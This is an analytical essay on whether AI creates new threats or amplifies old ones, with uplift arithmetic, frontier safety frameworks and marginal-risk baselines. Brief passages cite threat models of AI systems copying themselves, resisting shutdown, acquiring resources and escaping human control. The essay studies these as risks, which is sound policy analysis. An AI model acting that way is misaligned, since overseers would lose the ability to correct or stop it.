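On this argument, easier access can create a new kind of attacker, since a disturbed loner with a specialist's abilities has little precedent, even if each fact the loner uses is old. Wider access could therefore be worse than one would expect from the number of new users.

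Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is awkward for this argument. Amodei replies that if an attack requires great ability, the people who succeed will have great ability, whatever the larger group of would-be attackers is like. The reply is sound for difficult attacks, but it explains less about the many terrorist attacks that require little skill, where educated people have no such advantage.

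### Three barriers

Both arguments assume that AI removes enough of the barriers an attacker faces. A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an attacker must get past three barriers to cause some harm, and an attempt has a 0.1 probability of getting past each. The barriers are independent, so getting past one makes it no more likely that the attempt will get past another. Suppose also that AI can raise the probability at a barrier from 0.1 to 0.9.

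| Barriers that AI makes easy | Calculation | Chance of success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| One | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 | 111 |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.081 | 12 |
| Three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.4 |

Easing any one barrier multiplies the chance of success by nine. If the other two barriers are still hard, that raises the chance from 0.001 to 0.009. If they are already easy, the same help raises it from 0.081 to 0.729, an absolute increase 81 times larger. Someone measuring the help could fairly call it trivial in the first case, because more than 99 in 100 attempts would still fail, and transformative in the second, because an attack that usually failed would now usually succeed.

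An assessment can therefore become wrong even if the model doesn't change. If a new service or a different AI tool later removes the other barriers, help that once made little difference becomes decisive. A small experiment would also miss the early increases in the success rate, because 100 attempts would produce an average of 0.1 successes without AI and 0.9 with help at one barrier.

The example also complicates Amodei's argument. Help with one barrier adds almost nothing for a beginner who faces all three, but a great deal for a specialist who is stuck only at that one. Helping one such specialist adds as many successes as helping 81 beginners, if each person makes the same number of attempts. This may be why most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. AI has to help at nearly every barrier to turn a beginner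 into a new kind of attacker. Amodei accepts this, and he worries about a model that guides an average person through an entire process over weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way.

He also writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How alarming that is depends on whether the increase applies to the whole attack or to each barrier. In the invented example, doubling the chance that the whole attack succeeds would raise it from 0.001 to 0.002. Doubling the chance of passing each of the three barriers would raise it to 0.008, and tripling the chance at each would raise it to 0.027.

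Real barriers are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, the same careful and patient tenth of people would get past all three barriers, and everyone else would fail at all three. The chance of success without AI would then be 0.1, and help with only one barrier would not raise it, because the people helped would still fail at the other two. The real probabilities are also unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons.

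### Where a change of kind begins

If a large improvement can count as a new threat, somebody has to define how large it must be. Otherwise people can apply the label to any improvement that worries them. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), an interview study, shows how easily people can also withhold the label. One practitioner who deals with online abuse said of generative AI that "it's not that it changes the entire paradigm", but that it changes speed and ease of access. Götting calls a similar change in another field qualitative. People would have to agree on a test before more facts could settle which description is right.

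Bankston and Soltani propose that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. Radio beepers, which officers had to follow by car, fall short of that threshold because they made covert tracking only about 2.5 times cheaper. GPS tracking easily meets it. Bankston and Soltani admit that a tenfold line is "somewhat arbitrary", but a court can apply it, and people can check the result.

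The rule doesn't work well for attacks. In the three-barrier example, easing one barrier raises the chance of success ninefold, just short of the tenfold threshold. If the probability at that barrier had started at 0.09 instead of 0.1, the increase would have met it. Because the rule is based on ratios, it would also cover an increase from one in a billion to one in 100 million, which hardly matters, but not one from 20% to 80%, which matters a great deal.

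The FBI staffing example suggests a better test: whether the change removes a limit that people were relying on. In that example, the limit was the number of agents. For a dangerous skill, it might be that only trained specialists can complete the work. Researchers can specify the limit in advance, then test whether untrained people with AI can complete the work. If they can't, the claim of a new kind of threat fails, at least for that limit and that model. This test makes the claim possible to refute, although it is less tidy than a fixed ratio and people will disagree about which limits mattered.

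Easier access can amount to a new threat when it lets non-specialists carry out an attack that only specialists could carry out before. The historical record describes what specialists chose to do, so it becomes a poor guide to how many attacks to expect. Defences that depend on watching a small number of specialists may also no longer be enough.

### Capable people who do not attack

The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Batalis, the CSET researcher, told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to. David Manheim, the founder of another research organization, said that most people are busy and don't want to commit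 terrorism.

This is good evidence against the idea that only a lack of ability has prevented mass harm. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, who expects capable people to be unwilling. His argument is about people who want to do mass harm but have never had the ability, and nobody can learn much about them by observing biologists.

Amodei thinks a better version of the objection, which he rarely hears, is that the people AI would help most might not want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular victims, and would not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed individuals may also lack the patience for months of careful work, even with a model guiding them.

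Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Some ideological terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and a very rare motive needs to occur only once. In a note he adds that styles of murder seem to spread by imitation. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any technological change to explain the shift. If he is right, today's lack of interest could end suddenly. But the same history shows that violent people often ignore methods available to them, and Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

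Easier access may also create some motive. One practitioner interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* suggested that fraud had become so easy that people who had never been fraudsters might be tempted to try it. That is plausible for a profitable crime, but it is much less clear that ease would tempt anyone into mass murder.

### The precedent of web search

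Search engines also made scattered facts easy for millions of people to find, and no wave of biological attacks followed. Governments worried then too, and in the late 1990s the US Congress made it illegal, in narrow circumstances, to share bomb instructions, apparently without much effect, according to Semafor's *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. A sceptic can reasonably ask why the next improvement in access should be different.

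Amodei replies that some important steps and a great deal of practical know-how could never be found through search, and that by the end of 2023 language models were already going beyond Google for some parts of the process. People using search also have to put the pieces together themselves, and Götting expects most people to fail at that step.

The three-barrier example is consistent with both views. Search might have raised the probability at one barrier from 0.1 to 0.9 and still left the chance of success below 1%, so its harmless history doesn't guarantee that a tool that lowers the other two barriers would also be harmless. But AI might lower only one of those two and leave the other as hard as before, which would make the chance of success about 8%.

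Easier searching did a good deal of damage to privacy. Ardia explains in *Privacy and Court Records* that people generally regarded the harm from public court files as insignificant because the files were so hard to search, and that this protection is rapidly disappearing. The difficulty of searching was nearly the only barrier protecting the secrets in those files, whereas an attacker who has found every fact may still face several other barriers.

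## The case that some AI capabilities have no precedent

A threat can also be new because nobody could have carried it out before, however skilled or rich they were. Some AI companies have rules for this possibility in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards.

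OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 15 April 2025) most explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of risk. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It has Critical capability if there is a real risk that it would create a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the same two levels as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and introducing unprecedented ones.

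In general terms, the definitions for biology and computer security are as follows.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known kind of threat | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws |
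| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, completes the whole process of making a known or new one without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting some abilities to trusted users. If the model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against harmful actions by the model itself before its own staff use it on a large scale.

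At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. When it wrote version 2, it had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had.

The stricter rule makes sense if the model is dangerous before any customer uses it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions on its own. OpenAI also writes that there would be few public safeguards against a new and highly dangerous biological threat, and that novel cyber operations are usually the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

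Only part of this reasoning depends on novelty. A model that helped with an old but equally deadly attack would also be worth protecting from thieves. Defenders have less to learn from when a threat is new, which is a good reason to act earlier, but severity probably matters at least as much to the argument.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 of the framework clearly better than the previous version but still underspecified. It objected that the sections on safeguards do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework less of a commitment than it appears.

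Version 2 still seems to be in use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate document on how it complies with new laws that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite, but OpenAI included no replacement text and does not appear to have published any since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, still sorts its biological tests by High and Critical.

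In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI first rated a model Critical, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the existing definition.

### What OpenAI means by "net new"

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it. An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about as described using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI (the most capable models). The description can include the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them.

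High can cover models that increase *existing* risks even though every tracked risk must be new, because "existing" describes the route to the harm and "net new" describes the outcome. If a beginner makes a known weapon that only specialists could make before, the route is old, but a beginner succeeding at it is net new.

OpenAI's framework is consistent, but it uses novelty in two senses. The broader one, "net new", includes old harms that become cheaper, larger or possible for more people, which Brundage and colleagues would have classed as an expansion of existing threats. The narrower one, "no ready precedent", requires the route to harm to be new. OpenAI uses the broader sense to decide which risks to track and the narrower one to separate High from Critical.

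A practical advantage of this framework is that OpenAI would have to guard against Amodei's disturbed loner with a specialist's abilities whether that person is a new kind of threat or a worse version of an old one. Researchers could argue for years about which it is, but the answer affects only how early the safeguards must start and how strict they must be.

But the broad idea, read literally, excludes very little. Suppose attackers without AI can carry out at most 100 attacks a year, at a cost of 1,000 units each. If AI lets them carry out 101, or cuts the cost to 999, they are operating at a scale or cost that was impossible before. OpenAI presumably does not want to track such trivial changes, and its definition of High requires a *significant* increase. But the definition doesn't put a number on "significant", so much depends on the judgement of OpenAI's staff.

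A capability can also be described too broadly. "A criminal breaks into a company" has happened many times, while "one criminal breaks into 10,000 companies in a day" might have no precedent. The same model could help with both, so an AI developer that wanted to avoid tracking the capability could choose the first description.

A capability can also be unprecedented and still fail the other criteria. The first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered content so effective that almost anyone would act on it. Such a capability would surely have been new. OpenAI dropped the category in version 2 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed that society has to respond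 to persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

### How Anthropic and Meta draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High level for biology.

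Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets that team complete the whole project without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The model's effect is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

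Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern". A threshold it had added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current version describes more concretely the people involved and what they would lack, so testers have something to compare a model with.

The comparison will still be difficult because nobody can responsibly run such a project from start to finish as a test. Evaluators have to use harmless substitutes and judge how much the results carry over. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge also applies. A model might answer written questions as well as a leading specialist but still be unable to replace one in a laboratory.

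Despite its name, the novel threshold also depends on wider access. A rich group that managed to recruit the right specialist might already be able to develop a new weapon. With the model, many more groups could try, because they would no longer need the specialist. Anthropic's threshold therefore combines a new weapon with new attackers, whereas the first half of OpenAI's Critical definition for biology requires only that the model help an expert develop something new.

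The companies also respond differently. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to use protections at least as strong as those it already has for non-novel weapons, apply them to a wider set of uses, tell governments about the most worrying threats, and give them policy advice. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, so that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round a model's safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

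Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its other two thresholds cover AI systems that might sabotage important work and those that could automate research. Two leading developers broadly agree on what a new biological threat would look like, but only one applies the same distinction to computer security.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, first published in February 2025, instead rates a model as critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" at least one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified and Meta cannot reduce that risk enough. A model that would help significantly without making the whole scenario possible is rated only high risk. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its own five criteria.

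"Uniquely" in Meta's test means that the attack must be possible with the model and impossible without it. This can cover a new attacker using an old weapon, so in that respect the test is broader than OpenAI's "no ready precedent".

Meta's most serious level is too narrow in other respects. In the earlier example with three barriers, AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to about 73%. The attack was already possible, so a strict reader could say that the model did not uniquely enable it. If two companies released equally capable models on the same day, the same reader could say that neither was unique. Meta's high level provides some protection in such cases, but the most serious level would not cover a change that made a nearly hopeless attack likely to succeed.

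### Four kinds of novelty

The three companies use "new" to mean at least four different things.

| What is new | The change | Example in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon or method | People can cause harm by a means that did not exist | OpenAI's Critical level for biology, where an expert develops a new threat |
| The attacker | People who could not carry out an attack now can | Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons |
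| The scale | Attackers can cause far more harm, or attack far more targets, than before | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity |
| The degree of autonomy | An AI system does work for which attackers used to need people | OpenAI's Critical level for biology, where a model completes the whole process |

A threat can be new in one of these ways and old in the others. A lone expert might invent a method that only a handful of people could use. A million beginners might repeat an old fraud. An AI system might carry out a familiar attack alone, but only once and no better than a person would.

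OpenAI's Critical level mixes several kinds of novelty. In biology, a model can reach it by making a known threat if it does all the work itself. Only the autonomy is unprecedented in that case. In cybersecurity, skilled people have long found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It would be new for a model to find and exploit them in many well-defended systems with nobody directing it.

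Autonomy is perhaps the strongest example of a change in kind, because it can remove a limit that defenders rely on, the number of hours skilled criminals can work. If ten criminals each work 160 hours a month and an attack takes 80 hours of skilled labour, they can carry out 20 attacks a month. If AI cuts the labour to one hour per attack, they can carry out 1,600. If it cuts the labour to nothing, the number of criminals no longer limits the number of attacks, and a forecast based on how many skilled criminals exist would be useless. Computing power, money and the supply of targets would still limit attacks.

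A person using an AI system that works alone also needs no human accomplices. Human plots fail when someone loses their nerve or talks to the police. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of giving the plot away, it stays secret only 59% of the time. One person working with an AI system would keep it secret 90% of the time, provided the company running the system didn't notice.

Yet autonomy comes in degrees, and OpenAI's cybersecurity levels show how hard it is to find the boundary. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack against "hardened" ones. Both levels involve autonomous attacks from beginning to end, and part of the difference is how well the target is defended.

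OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated that family of models High rather than Critical because the two stronger cyber models could find flaws and produce pieces of attacks, but in tests could not complete autonomous attacks against hardened targets. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* had already counted the ability to develop working zero-day attacks as a sign of High capability. Both levels therefore involve unknown flaws, but Critical requires more of them, of every severity, in many better-protected systems and without help.

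This weakens the claim that OpenAI has found a natural boundary between old and new threats. In practice, the company has chosen a point on a scale at which it thinks the rules should change. The Critical level is still useful, just as a speed limit is useful even though driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly different from driving at 69.

The same is true of AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks because faster AI research could produce other dangers before anyone knows how to control them. One sign of Critical capability is a model producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. A fivefold speed-up could well create problems without precedent, but so could a fourfold one.

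### New results from old knowledge

Most inventions combine things that people already knew, so language models might be able to produce new threats even if, as the sceptics in the first section argued, they only repeat or rearrange what people have already written.

Suppose a field has 1,000 published techniques. They can be combined in 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. No scientist could examine them all, and most would be useless. But if one in a million of those groups of three led to something important, about 166 important discoveries could be made by combining techniques already published. A system that made one of them would have created something new using only known facts.

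The difficult part is choosing which combinations to pursue, and OpenAI has begun to test related abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation in which a model reads about a biological experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have read the answers. The sample is so small that only a large difference between models would be convincing. Still, a model that did very well could save researchers many failed experiments, and it could also help someone with bad intentions.

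A second evaluation asks a model to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately, which is sensible because a method can have one without the other. The company says it is concerned that scientific creativity could open dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

Recombination blurs the boundary between known and new threats, because a slight variation on a known threat is literally new but may need no new defences. OpenAI deals with this by requiring that a new biological threat also be highly dangerous, comparable with the agents that American health authorities place in their most serious class. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 has a similar purpose. Both companies define novelty partly by severity, which they measure against things that have already happened.

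That seems reasonable, since a new weapon that does less damage than existing ones gives people little more to fear. But it means that "unprecedented" in these policies usually refers to how someone could cause a catastrophe, and much less often to a catastrophe larger than any in history.

### Judging a threat that has never happened

The likelihood of an unprecedented attack can't be estimated from past cases, because there are none. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that experience with its earlier models is useful for existing risks, but that significant safeguards may be needed against net-new harms "that have never been realized".

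Developers use capability tests as a substitute for precedent. They divide a threat into steps and measure whether a model can do each one, or something similar and harmless. Turner describes a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried, without help, to carry out a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. Such a test can provide evidence about autonomy long before anyone attempts an attack. It provides little evidence about whether the model could cope with faulty equipment and contaminated samples in a real laboratory, and none about whether anyone would want to use the model for harm.

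The frameworks are also poorly suited to threats that nobody knows how to test for. One of OpenAI's five criteria is that a risk must be measurable, and the newest dangers are often the hardest to measure. For example, OpenAI considers whether a model could copy itself, resist being shut down, acquire resources and break the law to keep operating. This may be the least precedented risk in the framework, but OpenAI placed it in a lower-priority research category because it thought its account of the threat was not yet mature enough.

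OpenAI also puts nuclear weapons in the research category. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the subject on its own. Clear thresholds require tests, but relying on tests can draw the most attention to the dangers that are easiest to test. OpenAI responds by continuing to research the other dangers and moving them out of the research category when the evidence improves.

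Another way to handle missing evidence is to shift the burden of proof, so that a developer can act without first showing that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on Astra because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

This rule is safer than waiting for proof, but it can lead a company to restrict models that are in fact below the threshold. If a company tests 20 such models and the results are inconclusive for a quarter of them, it will restrict five unnecessarily. That number will grow if models improve faster than the tests, because once every model gets full marks on a test, the test can no longer show that any of them is below a higher limit.

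A company can make a reasoned decision about a safeguard even without data on the attack it guards against. Suppose a new kind of attack would do 9,000 units of damage, and a safeguard that costs 2 units a year would halve its probability. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the attack is more than about 1 in 2,250 a year, so the company only needs to know whether the probability is above that figure. If every expert consulted puts it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the safeguard is worth having even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of ten. If their estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the calculation isn't enough to decide, and the company has to choose how much it is willing to pay to avoid being wrong.

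## The case that small increases add up to unacceptable risk

Risk can also grow without any model crossing a threshold. If developers compare each new model with those already on the market, and each is only slightly riskier than the last, no single increase seems worth objecting to. After enough increases, the total risk may be far higher than anyone would have accepted at the start.

Whether an analyst notices small increases in risk adding up depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they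 used. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each model could then look "incrementally safe" while the combined risk became unacceptable.

A single company may compare its models with both a fixed baseline and rivals' models. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 when it decides which harms to track, but it can consider rivals' models when it decides how strictly to safeguard its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, described a similar split at Anthropic in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). At the time, Anthropic judged a model's dangers against a fixed 2023 baseline but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. So when a company announces that a model brings no significant increase in risk, readers need to know which comparison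 it made.

### Twenty small steps

Suppose expected harm before modern AI was 100 units a year, and each AI release raises it by 5% over the previous one.

| Release | Total risk | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 208 | 5% | 108% |
| 20th | 265 | 5% | 165% |

Suppose twenty releases each raise risk by 5%, starting from 100 units. A rule against any release that raises risk by more than 10% would allow all twenty. If a society had decided to tolerate at most 200 units, the fifteenth release would exceed that limit, but its assessment would show the same 5% increase as the fourteenth's. The constant percentage also hides that each release adds more risk than the last, from 5 units for the first to 12.6 for the twentieth.

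Limiting the increase from each release doesn't limit how fast total risk rises either. A developer whose next model would raise risk by 40% could instead release seven versions that each raise it by 5%, for a total increase of 41%, without breaking the 10% rule. Risk can also rise quickly when several developers release models. If six companies each release four models a year, and each model raises risk by 2%, the total rises by 61% in a year. A yearly limit for the whole industry would address both problems, but no company can enforce one alone.

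The example assumes that nothing reduces the risk. If defenders cut total risk by 4% after each release, twenty releases would raise it by only about 17%. If they cut it by 5%, it would end slightly below where it began. Assessors would find the same 5% increase at each release in all three cases, so their findings wouldn't show whether total risk was rising or falling.

Many models also replace earlier ones without adding much to what attackers can do, and 265 units might be tolerable if each is tiny. So the arithmetic doesn't prove that AI risk has become unacceptable, only that comparing each model with the last would not reveal it if it had.

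The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". It warns that several models may together produce a significant increase in risk even if none of them crosses a threshold for new harms, and that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. It also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline, because a company that kept to one could fall behind less careful rivals, and because some threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum does not choose between a fixed and a moving baseline, but suggests that the industry might benefit from a common approach.

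### Comparing a model with its rivals

In the most contested version of the post-AI baseline, a model's risk is measured against competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, examines this practice. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

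| Company | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
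| Meta | Rated a model critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considered how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Looked for "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that refuses the same help may protect nobody, while its safeguards still cost money and annoy customers.

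OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

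The last condition is weaker than it seems. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 11% and still be more protective than the rival. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the first condition, but the clause does not define a "meaningful" increase.

Williams and colleagues argue that a company must verify three things before it can safely lower its safeguards. The first is that the rival's model has passed the threshold, which developers find hard to determine even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. The second is that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is hard to check because companies keep some measures confidential and testers cannot observe them all from outside. The third is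 that lowering the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. If the company gets each judgement right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 51% of the time. Commercial pressure may also bias the errors towards weaker safeguards.

The total risk from deliberate misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the weaker model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

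The effect of a model's safeguards depends on how many people switch to another model when it refuses. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want help causing some harm, 80 first ask a famous model that refuses, and 20 ask an obscure rival that helps. If all 80 switch to the rival, everyone gets help whether or not the famous model refuses. If only 20 of them switch, 40 people get help, and removing the famous model's safeguards would raise that number to 100.

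Two models can also help with different parts of a task. In the earlier example with three barriers, a model that eases one barrier raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.9%. Using a second model to ease another barrier as well raises it to 8.1%. A developer that tested either model alone would miss most of the combined increase.

The argument that competitors' models already pose the same risk is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives bad health advice harms its own users, so a second one exposes more people to harm even if the first is just as bad. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the chance that at least one escapes.

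People who make this case fear that standards could erode even if companies judged their marginal risk correctly. If one company weakened its safeguards, many others might do the same at once. Or each company might make a small, defensible reduction while nobody tracks the total. Companies in other industries rarely measure their risk against that of competitors. Biosecurity researchers sometimes do, since one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are under strict oversight.

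### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic has since replaced the clause that Williams and colleagues examined. The clause was an exception to Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer makes that commitment. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. A page it updated on 2 December 2026 still listed version 3.4 as current.

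The new commitments about competitors cover three situations. The first two involve models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
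- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay in a close race in which even one leading rival has weak safeguards, which is also where small increases seem most likely to add up. The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and in November 2026 the company did pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could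 keep up. A company can evidently hold back without having specifically promised to, though it is then also freer to change its mind.

The policy's reporting rules address accumulation more directly. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report assessing the absolute risk that remains from each threat it tracks after its safeguards are applied. It has committed to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust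 must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

These rules would make a rise in the total easier to notice, but they would not prevent it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own reports. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A personal post on the update, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old promise was never as binding as it looked, because the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

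### When everyone's share looks small

Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

The risks from individual AI developers can add up to a much larger total risk. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 65%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls to 61%, which removes about 6% of the total risk rather than a tenth. If all ten withdraw, these companies pose no risk of causing it.

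Each company's marginal risk can look negligible when all the companies are very reckless. If each of the ten has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is 99.9%, and one company's withdrawal reduces it by only a tenth of a percentage point because the other nine are so dangerous. If all ten used similar technology with the same hidden flaw, one company withdrawing might make no difference.

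A company can be correct that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, even if the industry as a whole is taking an intolerable risk. If there are ten developers, a company deciding for itself compares the risk from ten with the risk from nine. A government, or a group of companies negotiating a joint limit, can compare ten developers with none, or ten careless developers with ten careful ones. Small marginal risks are therefore a poor argument against a joint limit, and they may even be a sign that only a joint limit would work.

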